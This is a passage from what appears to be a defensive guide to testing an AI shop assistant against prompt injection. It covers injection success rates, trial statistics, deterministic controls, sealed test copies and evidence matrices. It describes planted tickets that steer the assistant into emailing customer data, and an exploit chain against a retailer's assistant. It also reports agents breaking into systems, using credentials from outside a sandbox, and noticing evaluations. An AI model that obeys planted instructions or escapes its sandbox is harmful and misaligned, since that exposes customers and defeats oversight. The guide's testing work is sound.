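Coverage of the attacks is also patchy. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public collections into 444,498 distinct attack texts and classified thousands of them by how they work on the model, such as imitating a system message or giving it a reason to comply. Widely used agent benchmarks tested only some of these mechanisms. In LLMail-Inject, a public competition to hijack an email assistant, contestants favoured the mechanisms that the benchmarks undersample.

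Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and another competition achieved their goal. This low rate offers little reassurance, because it includes everyone's failed experiments. A contestant needs only one submission that works, and a real attacker would discard the failures.

### Results for 2026 models

Developers now publish injection rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and the table gives the main figures. The figures for Opus 4.6 and for coding with Opus 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reading of Anthropic's cards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the results on Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's own figures.

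| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.0%, or 2.1% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.5% |
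| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | OpenAI's indirect attacks | Average over attempts | 3.8% |

Models have clearly improved, but the setting matters as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in one setting and usually failed to resist them in another. Figures from different tests can't be compared, so the two coding rows don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than its predecessor, since the attacks it faced may have been better.

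OpenAI's results include a test that makes a model look more robust than it is. OpenAI used attacks written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol then failed on only about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, which mostly shows that the training worked against that attacker. On Gray Swan's benchmark, which used indirect attacks from another source, attacks succeeded in one in five scenarios within 15 attempts.

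Later models appear to be better still. In September Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external indirect-injection benchmark, and OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also reports that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, so good results on the injection tests don't mean the model is safer in every respect.

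A retailer can reasonably use these figures to choose a model, but they can't replace a link test on the shop assistant, which has its own prompt, tools and attackers. Those attackers may file far more than 15 tickets. The retailer should also check which safeguards come with a rented model, because "safeguards" in a contract could mean older or improved ones. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, the older safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

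### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the tester runs *n* independent trials and no attack succeeds. The true rate may still be above zero. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 trials the limit is about 3%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. By the same formula, the true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, if those scenarios are a fair sample of the ones that matter.

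Three per cent is far too high for a busy path. Say the retailer wants at most a 5% chance of any leak over 1,000 sessions. The rate per session must then satisfy

$$1-(1-p)^{1000}\le0.05$$

which gives about 0.005%, or one session in 19,500. To bring the upper limit down that far, the tester needs about 58,000 trials without a single success.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the rate | Chance of a leak in 1,000 sessions at that limit |
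|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.0051% | 5% |

If one attack succeeds during testing, the number of trials needed rises to about 92,000. Even a path with only 20 sessions a year could still have a 45% chance of a leak within the year after 100 clean trials.

Link tests can reduce the number of trials needed. In the illustrative figures for path B, the search picks the ticket 30% of the time, and the email goes out in half the cases where the model obeys. If those two figures are right, the model can be allowed to follow planted tickets about 0.034% of the time, and a tester who plants the ticket needs about 8,800 clean trials. But an attacker can get the ticket picked more than 30% of the time, and the tester then needs more trials.

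The 58,000 trials would cost about £2,900 at 5p a session, which is less than a year of path A's expected losses, but it is hard to make them independent. A tester who runs each of ten tickets 5,840 times learns a great deal about those tickets, but has still tried only ten wordings. If none of them works, up to 26% of wordings in general could still work. Even that limit assumes that attackers choose wordings at random, when a sensible attacker keeps the best one. The trials also have to start again whenever the model is replaced or the system prompt is edited. Rate testing alone therefore can't clear a busy path, which is the main reason for putting a deterministic control on it.

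Small samples also make comparisons between versions unreliable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest, as examples, 100 trials for each type of attack and a rule that blocks a release if the Unsafe Action Rate rises by more than two percentage points. If the true rate is 5% before and after an update, chance alone would trigger that rule about one time in five. A team that follows their advice to use confidence intervals and calculate the sample size needed will notice this problem.

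### Testing a rule

A deterministic control needs a different kind of test. Given the same input and the same records, the recipient rule always gives the same answer, so running one case a thousand times adds nothing. The tester should leave the model out, call the email code directly and work through the kinds of input it can receive:

- the logged-in customer's own address, which must work
- another customer's address, and a stranger's
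- two addresses at once, or a second one in the copy field
- the right address with different capitals or stray spaces
- a session in which nobody has logged in
- an address that the customer changed a minute ago
- a failure of the customer database, when the code should send nothing.

A developer who writes tests from the rule's description may miss the last two cases, because they depend on what surrounds the rule.

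After running the test cases, the tester looks for ways around the control, starting with the list of tools and exits in the inventory. These include anything else that can send data out or change what the rule relies on. For example, another program might be able to use the same mail account, or the model or a caller to the support line might be able to change the address on file. Earlier failures suggest where to look. The rules worked on the inputs their designers had in mind, but Copilot's filter missed one way of writing a link, Salesforce's list contained a domain that had expired, and Claude Code's approval rule exempted the command that leaked the keys.

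The permission filter also needs to be tested over time. A tester can mark a public article as staff-only, then search for it as a customer every few minutes until it no longer appears in the results. The delay is how long path D stays open after every such change.

The whole-path test then confirms that the system uses the rule. The tester can replace the model with a short script that makes the attacker's tool calls, since the control is supposed to hold whatever the model does, and a model that ignored the ticket would hide a broken rule. The tester should also switch the rule off once and check that data gets out. If it doesn't, either something else is blocking the attack or the test is faulty, as in Leong's experiment, where a bug made GPT-5.1 look safe.

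This kind of testing can miss a case nobody thought of, so it isn't absolute proof either. But a developer can find and close a gap in a rule, and the fix works for every wording of the ticket.

### Clean state, honest scoring and isolation

One trial can contaminate the next. A note saved during the first run of path C may cause the refund in the second, and the tester will then attribute the refund to the wrong supplier page. Between trials, the tester should restore the memory, document index, caches, order records and support mailbox from a saved copy. The mailbox is included because the assistant can email a planted ticket back to it. Path C needs memory to persist between sessions, so the tester should reset after each trial, not after each session.

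The model's description of its actions is poor evidence, because it may include a refund that never went through or omit an email that did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend scoring tests by tool requests, changed files and network traffic records, and never using the system under test as its own grader. If each invented customer has a unique string, testers can search outgoing traffic for those strings and find a leak through an image address as easily as one through email. This search won't catch paraphrased leaks, so a person needs to look for those.

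When another model has to judge whether, for example, a reply reveals the content of a staff-only article, people should check a sample of its verdicts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest checking 10% to 20%. Nasr and colleagues found that automated attackers learned to earn high scores without achieving the goal, so they checked the successful attacks by hand. In their competition, AgentDojo's automatic scoring was also sometimes wrong, and human judges had to settle appeals.

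The copy has to be sealed because an agent under test can do real damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into systems at Hugging Face during internal training and testing. Anthropic tested its own models on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The shop assistant's copy should have no live passwords or keys, a mail server that records messages without delivering them, a refund tool connected to a dummy ledger, and saved versions of the suppliers' pages. The network should block everything else.

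The model may notice that it is in a sealed copy, and better engineering only partly removes this drawback. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In 43% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's behavioural audits, signs inside Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does. Those audits weren't injection tests, so they don't show whether the shop assistant would be more careful in the copy than on the website.

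The retailer can make the copy less obvious by giving its customers plausible names, untidy order histories and ordinary complaints, and by mixing attacks with many harmless requests. It can also compare how the assistant handles routine questions in the copy and in the live logs. If the handling differs, the injection rates measured in the copy may not apply to the live system. The recipient rule works the same way whether or not the model treats the copy as a test.

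## Recording which evidence supports which path

After a few weeks of testing, the retailer has a folder of results. One file lists the email addresses that the recipient rule rejected, another holds the log of several hundred planted tickets, and a developer has sent a message saying that the permission filter works. Six months and two releases later, the team will struggle to tell which results still apply and which path each one belongs to. The reviewer therefore keeps an evidence matrix, a table that links each abuse path to its steps, controls and evidence.

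### One entry, field by field

This is a complete entry for the recipient rule, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path | B: a ticket causes customer data to leave by email |
| Link | B4: the model emails the data to the outsider |
| Control | Recipient rule in the email code (deterministic) |
| Claim | The code sends only to the address on file for the logged-in customer, and sends nothing if nobody is logged in or the customer database fails |
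| Evidence | Log of 46 direct calls, and of a whole-path run with the rule on and then off |
| Result and limit | All 46 calls gave the right answer, and data left only with the rule off. The test did not cover images, links or stolen passwords |
| Place and version | Sealed copy, release 41 |
| Date | 12 November 2026 |
| Owner | Lead developer for customer email |
| Cancelled by | Any change to the email code or to the way the code identifies the customer |

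The claim needs the most care because a test must be able to show that it is false. "Email is secure" does not meet this requirement. If the claim names the permitted address and the two failure cases, the next tester knows what to try.

The limit should appear beside the result because people tend to copy only the result into a summary. For a probabilistic control, the limit includes the highest failure rate that the trials leave possible, so the entry for 300 attempts without a failure is "up to 1%", not zero. The version recorded for such a test should cover the model, system prompt and search settings as well as the code. The owner field should name the person who will rerun the test, because when it names a whole department, usually nobody reruns it.

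A matrix that lists open paths would also help an attacker, so the retailer should restrict who can read it and keep it out of the document index. If it were indexed, a fault like path D could let the assistant quote it to a customer.

### Evidence borrowed from another path

A result counts only for the link, entry point and version tested, because each link has its own precondition and a test of one precondition may not cover another.

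The mistake is easy to make with the refund tool, which both path A and path C reach. Suppose testers use the chat to try to talk the assistant into undue refunds, the refund system refuses them all, and someone writes "refund tool tested" beside both paths. But in every test, the customer wanted the refund and clicked the confirmation button. Path C causes a refund that the order's owner never asked for, on an order that may satisfy every rule. The tests didn't check whether the system would wait for a click in that case, so they are no evidence about C4.

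Evidence about one text box may not apply to another in the same app. In July 2026 the security firm Rein Security published a report on an unnamed major retailer's assistant. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the main chat filtered out requests unrelated to shopping more strictly than the search field, where text could bypass the filter. The researchers also found that the product comparison feature would fetch outside content they controlled. They say they then obtained internal prompt text and details of the tools, and later ran their own code in the assistant's backend. Rein told the retailer on 13 March and said the flaws were still there on 16 July.

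A tester who tried off-topic requests only in the chat would have found that the filter worked. If the matrix had a single entry for "intent filter", that result would have seemed to apply to the whole assistant. With one row per entry point, the row for the search field would have been empty because the tester had not tried it.

Rein, a vendor, set out to show that filters on a model's input and output are not enough, and it recommends monitoring what agents do as they run. Since the retailer is anonymous, outsiders can't check the claim about running code. The fifth stage, finding keys for a map service in the app's traffic, doesn't seem to depend on the other four, so "five-stage chain" may overstate how closely the faults were connected. The difference between the two text boxes is more believable, because a team could easily add a filter to one screen and forget another.

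### A scale for the strength of evidence

The developer's message about the permission filter and the log of 46 calls are both evidence, but they deserve different weight. The scale below has six levels, each of which removes the main doubt left by the one before.

| Level | Evidence | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Document | A design or a colleague's message describes the control | Nobody built it, or someone switched it off |
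| 2. Configuration | A person has inspected the running settings or code | The control is on but faulty |
| 3. Component | A tester has called the control directly | It fails against someone who studies it |
| 4. Link | Testers who know how the control works have tried to get past it | The rest of the system bypasses it or changes what reaches it |
| 5. Whole path | The complete path has run in a sealed copy | The live system differs from the copy |
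| 6. Production | Live logs confirm the claim | The logs are incomplete, or conditions change |

An entry should reach a level only after passing the levels below it. A whole-path run tests only one ticket and one address, so without the direct calls it would be weaker evidence than level 3.

The level rates the strength of the evidence, not how well the control works. If adaptive testers get past a classifier in 40% of attempts, the retailer has level 4 evidence that the classifier is poor. A matrix that showed only the level would make the classifier look effective, so the result needs its own column.

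Production logs count as level 6 evidence only if they test the claim. A month without complaints is not a test, because customers whose data leaked may not know. For the recipient rule, the reviewer can compare the recipient of every email the mail server sent that month with the address on file for the customer in that session. If they all match, the claim held for that month. The claim that the model ignores planted tickets will probably never get above level 5, because nobody knows which tickets in the live index are attacks, so the reviewer can't make a similar comparison.

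Auditors already make some of these distinctions. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies companies' security, has assessors check whether a policy exists and, separately, how often the company dealt with the issues it found. A draft chapter of an OWASP standard, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, treats human approval as three controls that "require separate evidence": the policy on which actions need approval, the code that blocks an action until approval arrives, and the log of approvals. A retailer with an excellent policy but no code to block unapproved actions would have level 1 evidence for the blocking control.

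### When a result expires

Many organisations review their controls once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* call for a review of audit policies at least annually or upon significant changes. An annual review date is a sensible backstop, but most results on an AI assistant will expire sooner because something has changed. The "cancelled by" field records in advance which changes are significant for each result.

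| Change | Results it cancels | Results that survive |
|---|---|---|
| The provider replaces the model, or a developer edits the system prompt | How often the model follows planted text | Direct tests of the recipient rule and the refund check |
| A new program gets access to the mail account | The claim that nothing else can send email | Direct tests of the recipient rule |
| The retailer rebuilds the document index | Tests of the permission filter, and retrieval rates | Direct tests of the refund check |
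| The assistant starts accepting photos | None, but the new entry point has no evidence yet | All |

A measured rate no longer applies once the model changes, even if the provider describes the update as minor. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was much less willing than Opus 4.5 to install a harmful skill, so the rate for Opus 4.5 would overstate the risk with Opus 4.6.

The triggers have to include changes to permissions as well as code. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare was dangerous because it had an extra permission, and a list of triggers that covered only code could miss such a change.

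Some providers may update a model without changing its name. The retailer should ask for a fixed version and log the version with each reply. If the provider offers neither, the entry should expire after a few weeks, and the owner can rerun a small sample in the meantime. A small sample will show a large change in behaviour but will probably miss a modest one.

Cancelling a result means that nobody knows whether the control still works. The old entry should stay in the matrix with the reason for its cancellation, so that the next tester can start from the attacks that came closest to succeeding.

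### From the links to the path

A path is closed if a deterministic control cuts any one of its links. Showing that a control does this usually requires several claims to all be true. For example, the recipient rule closes path B only if the code rejects other addresses, nothing else under the assistant's control can send email, and an attacker can't change the address on file.

Let *e(c)* be the evidence level of claim *c*, counted as 0 if the test failed or a change has cancelled the result. If *D(p)* is the set of links on path *p* that have a deterministic control, and *C(ℓ)* is the set of claims that the cut at link *ℓ* needs, the strength of the case for path *p* is

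$$s(p)=\max_{\ell\in D(p)}\ \min_{c\in C(\ell)}e(c)$$

A cut is only as well supported as its weakest claim. A path needs only one cut, so its strength is that of its best-supported cut, or 0 if no link in the path has a deterministic control.

Suppose the recipient rule has reached level 5 and the claim about the address on file has reached level 3. The claim that nothing else can send email is at level 2, because someone has only looked at the mail server's settings. The case for path B is therefore at level 2, and more tests of the recipient rule would not raise it. A tester can raise it to level 3 in an afternoon by trying to send email in other ways from the assistant's service account.

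The formula uses only the order of the levels. Averaging them would make no sense, because level 4 isn't twice as strong as level 2, and a high average could hide an untested claim.

Stacked probabilistic controls often fail together, so their failure rates should not simply be multiplied. Suppose testers try the same set of tickets against three safeguards separately. Staff approval misses 20%, a classifier misses 8%, and the model follows the instructions in 5%. The matrix should list 5%, the rate for the best single safeguard, rather than their product, 0.08%, until someone sends tickets through all three in order and measures the combined rate.

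Four words are enough for a path's status:

- *Closed* means that a deterministic cut has enough evidence behind it.
- *Reduced* means that the path depends on probabilistic controls with a measured rate.
- *Unproven* means that the evidence is missing or cancelled.
- *Open* means that a test got through.

The evidence needed depends on the harm. For path B, where nobody can take the data back, the retailer might require level 5 evidence for the rule and level 3 for the claims the rule relies on.

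### The matrix for paths A to D

To save space, the table leaves out the owners and the full list of cancelling changes. All tests took place in November 2026 and used the sealed copy of release 41.

| Link | Control and claim | Result and limit | Level | Date and standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Refund check: the system pays only what the rules and the order record allow | 52 direct calls and a scripted attacker produced no undue refund. It can't tell whether a kettle was broken | 5 | 10 Nov, valid |
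| B3 | Classifier and model training: the model rarely follows planted tickets | 7 of 1,200 adaptive attempts succeeded | 4 | 4 Nov, cancelled 20 Nov by a new model |
| B4 | Recipient rule: email goes only to the address on file | 46 direct calls and a whole-path run passed. Email only | 5 | 12 Nov, valid |
| B4 | Mail account: nothing else under the assistant's control can send email | Attempts from eight other components failed | 3 | 13 Nov, valid |
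| B4 | Account page: an attacker can't change the address on file | 20 direct attempts failed. Telephone support not tested | 3 | 13 Nov, valid |
| C4 | Owner's click: no refund goes out unless the owner asked for it | The design document describes the button. No test | 1 | Gap |
| D2 | Permission filter: the search returns only what the customer may read | 200 searches returned no staff-only article, but a newly restricted article stayed visible for 40 minutes | 5 | 11 Nov, valid |

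Path A is closed for refunds that break the rules. The entry doesn't cover customers who lie about the condition of a kettle. The returns desk handles those cases.

The new model invalidated the result for B3, but path B stays closed because none of the three claims about B4 depends on the model. If the retailer had relied only on the classifier and the model, the path's status would have gone from reduced to unproven on 20 November, possibly without anyone on the team knowing about the provider's change.

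Path C is unproven. The entry for A2 concerns the same refund system, but it shows only that the order qualifies. To test C4, someone has to plant a note, start a session as a customer with a qualifying order, and check that the refund stays pending when nobody clicks. The gap needs an owner and a date, like any other entry.

Path D is closed except for 40 minutes after each change of permissions. The retailer can accept this delay, shorten it or have staff publish sensitive articles as restricted from the start. Recording the path only as "closed" would be wrong on any day when a manager restricts an article.

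### An argument for someone who was not there

The people who ran the tests can read the matrix without help, but a director who has to approve the launch, or an engineer who joins a year later, will not know why three rows about email together show that a path is closed. An assurance case, a format from safety engineering, explains this by setting out a claim, the reasons for believing it, the evidence for each reason and the doubts that remain.

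For path B, the claim could be that in release 41 a planted support ticket can't make the shop assistant email customer data to an outsider.

| Reason | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every email goes to the address on file for the logged-in customer | Direct calls, and a whole-path run with the rule on and off | The live system may differ from the copy. A month of mail logs would settle this |
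| Nothing else the assistant controls can send email | Attempts from eight other components | A developer may connect another program later, which would cancel the result |
| An attacker can't change the address on file | Attempts through the account page | Someone might talk the telephone support team into changing it |

The director knows that the doubt about telephone support is unresolved. They can accept it, since an attacker would first have to pick a customer and deceive a member of staff, or they can ask for a test of the support line before the launch.

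The claim also covers only email. Data can still escape in the address of an image, and that path needs its own case. If a summary for the board shortens the claim to "customer data cannot leak", the three reasons no longer support it.

The format's weakness is that the person writing the case usually wants the claim to be true, and a fluent writer can make a convincing case from level 1 evidence. It helps if someone who did not build or test the control writes the doubts, and if each piece of evidence is labelled with its level from the matrix.

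### Mapping the matrix to outside requirements

Customers, insurers and auditors often ask whether a system meets a published standard. The retailer can use the matrix to answer them by adding a column that lists the requirement each entry helps to satisfy. Four sources are relevant, and they were at very different stages in late 2026.

| Source | What it contains | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) | 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters | Version 1.0 is stable, and 1.01 is in preparation |
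| Agent Control Standard | A common way to attach enforceable policies to agent software | Early version, with OWASP since September |
| Framework Crosswalk | Links from 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks | Published in September |
| NIST control overlays | Selections of existing security controls for five uses of AI | A concept paper and one outline |

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* is the closest match to the evidence matrix because each of its requirements begins with "Verify that". It has three levels of assurance and recommends at least Level 2 for most production systems. These levels set how demanding the controls should be and are separate from the six levels of evidence above. Beard writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the standard covers human approval for high-impact actions and permission checks while an agent runs, so the matrix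 rows for the owner's click and the recipient rule fit within it. Beard also argues that governance documents alone don't prove that controls work, which holds even though Beard's employer, LRQA, sells security testing.

The requirements can also improve the tests. The draft chapter on agents requires an approval to show the complete details of the action, apply only to those details, work only once and expire. For path C, a tester could therefore try to use a customer's click approving a £20 refund to release a £200 one.

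The entry should include the version of the standard, as OWASP recommends. Requirement C9.4.3 is about changing agents' credentials on a schedule in version 1.0, but in the earlier draft it was about logs that reveal tampering. Without the version, an auditor who reads "C9.4.3, passed" could think of the wrong test.

OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines hooks rather than a compliance checklist. Hooks are points where an agent platform lets outside code inspect a step and enforce a policy on it. According to Business Wire, the standard appeared in May 2026 as free, open-source software, coordinated by people at the security vendor Zenity. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced on 2 September that it had received the standard as a donation. Pillar Security, a founding contributor, has written about version 0.1.0. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control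 Specification with the same initials, so the matrix should give the full name. The retailer could enforce its recipient rule through a hook, but would still need evidence that every email passes through it, since an old receipts script running outside the agent platform would bypass it.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links vulnerabilities from four lists to frameworks from NIST, ISO, MITRE ATLAS and others, which saves work when customers ask about different frameworks. If a team uses a language model to fill in the mapping column instead, the Cloud Security Alliance warns that the mappings can look valid while citing categories that don't exist. It says a simple automated check against the official list will catch these errors.

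NIST's overlays don't yet give the retailer anything to comply with. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a set of controls, with added guidance, adapted from a standard baseline for a particular use. The controls come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue. NIST had aimed to publish a first draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By early December 2026, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. The outline covers predictive AI, whereas the shop assistant falls under the planned overlays for assistants and single agents. NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super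 intelligence" in their writing. In the meantime, the retailer can map its entries directly to SP 800-53. The permission filter fits access enforcement (AC-3), and the recipient rule fits information flow enforcement (AC-4).

### Why compliance does not close a path

These sources organise requirements by type of control or risk. A path crosses several types, and a control can satisfy a requirement at one point while the path goes through another. For example, the retailer could show an auditor a working approval step on its email tool, pass the requirement on external messages, and still lose customer data through an image in the chat.

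A control can also exist without being connected to policy enforcement. Microsoft compared one of its toolkits for governing AI agents with the ten risks in an OWASP list for language models that predates the 2025 edition. The toolkit had ways to detect nine of them, but for six of the ten, detection modules ran as separate utilities outside the part of the toolkit that enforces policy. A buyer could truthfully have heard that the toolkit covered nine of the ten risks, but someone following a ticket along path B would also have asked whether the detector could stop the email.

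A failed requirement doesn't show that a path is open, either. If the retailer never changes the assistant's credentials, it fails C9.4.3 in version 1.0, but the recipient rule still blocks path B as long as nobody steals those credentials. OWASP states that AISVS is not a risk management framework and doesn't define how to assess risk. Requirement numbers therefore belong in their own column of the matrix, not in the evidence column.

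## Practical difficulties of running a joint review

The retailer's evidence matrix lists an owner for every test result, but nobody owns path B as a whole. The support team runs the ticket store, the search team runs the index, the identity team runs the login, and two more teams look after the chat and the email code. The path can therefore stay open even if each team does its own job well.

### Who owns a path

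The problem appears when someone reports path B. The search team replies that the search is supposed to find tickets. The email team points out that the assistant had permission to send email, and the chat team blames the model's provider. Each team is partly right, and nobody starts work on a fix.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey on who decides how AI agents log in and what they can reach. Security teams led in 28% of organisations, developers in 21%, IT in 19% and identity teams in 9%, while another 9% had no clear owner. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that the survey had 228 respondents, and that 15% didn't know who would be responsible if an agent did something unintended. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, sponsored the survey. The figures on who leads cover only logins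 and access, which are one part of a path, so ownership of whole paths may well be less clear.

A company can give each path a single owner, or it can have all the teams review the paths together. Microsoft favours sharing the work among engineering, product and design. A shared review is better at finding paths because each team knows things the others don't. For example, only the search team may know that a new ticket becomes searchable within minutes. After the meeting, though, everyone can assume that someone else will act. To prevent this, GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo*, the software company's guide for its own staff, calls for an issue for each threat, with a named person and a due date. The issue goes first to the project manager, who passes it on.

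A single owner keeps the work moving but can't change other teams' code. Neither company gives figures on which arrangement works better. It seems sensible to combine them, with the teams finding the paths together and then giving each path an owner who can switch off the tool that does the harm. For path B, the owner is the head of customer email, who can stop the leak at night without asking four other teams. The owner also needs a director's backing, so that the other teams answer by an agreed date.

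### One event under several names

In Baron's survey, 63% agreed that different teams in their organisation describe AI agents inconsistently. The same happens with attacks. Three teams could record one leak on path B like this:

| Team | Likely name | What makes it severe |
|---|---|---|
| Application security | Indirect prompt injection | What the attacker can reach, and whether a victim has to click |
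| Data governance | Personal data breach | How many customers it affects and how sensitive the data is |
| Model safety | Failure to ignore instructions in data | How often the model obeys |

A search of the records for "breach" will find only one of the three. The ratings may also conflict, since the model safety team could rate a model well for obeying only one ticket in 200, even if that ticket exposes 150 customers.

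Specialists can disagree even when they use the same scale. The US National Vulnerability Database gives EchoLeak a CVSS score of 7.5 (High), while the Spanish security institute INCIBE lists it at 9.3 (Critical). *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, gives one risk two CVSS scores because the attacker needs high privileges in one scenario and none in the other.

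Microsoft's severity guide for AI systems bases the rating on the result. A prompt injection is Critical if it steals another user's data without a click and Important if the user has to click. If it only changes the model's output, the guide calls it a "content-related issue" and leaves it to a separate process. The guide also treats system prompt extraction as out of scope, although hidden context exposure is one of the ten risks on OWASP's 2026 list.

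These differences affect which reports get a response. GitHub offers no reward for showing that untrusted text can steer its Copilot assistant unless the reviewer also demonstrates a concrete impact, such as exposing data from someone else's repository. A reviewer who reports only link B3 to a supplier with such a policy can expect a rejection, so the report should describe the whole path.

Inside the retailer, teams can solve this by first recording each event as a plain sentence, such as "a stranger's ticket made the assistant email Ben's order history to the stranger". Each team then adds its own name for the event and its own rating. The teams shouldn't average the ratings, because each one measures something different.

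### When a supplier reveals little

The shop assistant depends on a hosted model and may use connectors and tool servers that other companies run. The retailer can't inspect their code and may not notice when it changes. GCVE's record for EchoLeak marks Copilot as an exclusively hosted service and gives no affected version number, so customers had no version to check or update to install.

Tool servers pose a further problem because the model reads the descriptions they supply. Huang and colleagues found that the MCP specification doesn't require the connecting program to check those descriptions, and that five of the seven programs they tested didn't check them before use. A retailer can store a hash, a short fingerprint, of each description it approves and block the tool if the fingerprint changes. Schneider points out that the fingerprint stays the same if the supplier changes what the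 tool does but not its description. A description may also state limits that the server doesn't enforce. GitHub treats the "read-only" label on its own MCP tools as advice to the connecting program, and the server can access whatever the user's credentials allow.

The retailer should put its questions in writing before it signs a contract, and agree what to assume if no answer comes.

| Question for the supplier | Assumption without an answer |
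|---|---|
| Can we fix the model version, and how much notice do you give of changes? | The model may change on any day |
| What do you store, for how long, and who else's text can reach it? | It keeps everything, and anyone can write to it |
| Which outside services can your component contact? | It can send our data anywhere |
| Whose permissions does the connector use, and can we narrow them? | An attacker can use everything that account can reach |
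| Do you log every tool call, with the tool's version and inputs? | There will be no record after an attack, so we must keep our own |
| Which injection reports will you fix? | Only those that show a complete path to harm |

The pessimistic answers are useful only if they change the design. For example, if a connector might send data anywhere, the retailer can withhold customer records from it or add a network rule that lets it reach only one destination.

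Some suppliers will offer a certificate instead of answers. Certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires an outside audit and lasts a year, with quarterly retests. The standard's list of evidence is a good source of questions, since it includes the settings that show which services an agent may reach and a log of each tool call. But the audit covers some controls, called supplemental, only if the supplier opts in. According to Schneider's account of the July 2026 version, detecting changed tool descriptions is one of these. The retailer should ask for the signed list of controls that the audit covered.

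### Changes that reopen the review

An update can invalidate an old test result or create a path that isn't in the matrix. GitLab tells teams to revisit a threat model when the feature or the setting in which people use it changes, or when reviewers find gaps. For an assistant, five kinds of change matter most.

| Change | Example on the shop assistant | How the team can notice |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A developer adds a tool that runs code to analyse sales | The release stops if the live tool list differs from the inventory |
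| New writer to a store | Chat transcripts start to enter the document index | A daily job compares the sources of new passages with the inventory |
| Wider permission | The service account gains access to staff records | A daily job compares the account's permissions with a saved copy |
| New model | The provider retires the old version | The software logs the model version with each reply and raises an alert |
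| Memory switched on or shared more widely | Notes from one customer's session load into everyone's | The memory settings sit in version control, and a change needs the path owner's approval |

Most of these checks compare a saved list with the running system, so the inventory has to be a file that software can read, not a drawing in a slide deck. Automated checks are less likely to detect a change in who uses something. When the retailer connected its staff search to the public chat, the search code may not have changed. A question on the release form about who can now write, read or spend something that they couldn't before can catch this kind of change.

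Developers would soon stop reporting small changes if each one led to weeks of work. The path owner can first check whether a change adds a source, store, tool, exit or group of readers, or widens what any of them can do. If it does, the teams search the graph again from that point. A new model adds none of these, so the testers usually only need to repeat the tests whose results the change invalidated.

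No trigger on the shop assistant will catch an agent that the sales team independently connected to the ticket store. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) suggests that such agents are common. The retailer can look for them by listing every account that reads the ticket store or sends email, but this works poorly where people and agents share accounts. In Baron's survey, 43% of organisations ran agents under shared service accounts, and only 32% could very clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's.

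### A short review and a full one

Schneider suggests that a team mark up its architecture diagram today, hold one workshop on a single attack this week and draw its first attack tree this month. He doesn't say how many hours each stage takes or how many threats a team finds in it. The times below are rough guesses for a system the size of the shop assistant.

| | Short review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
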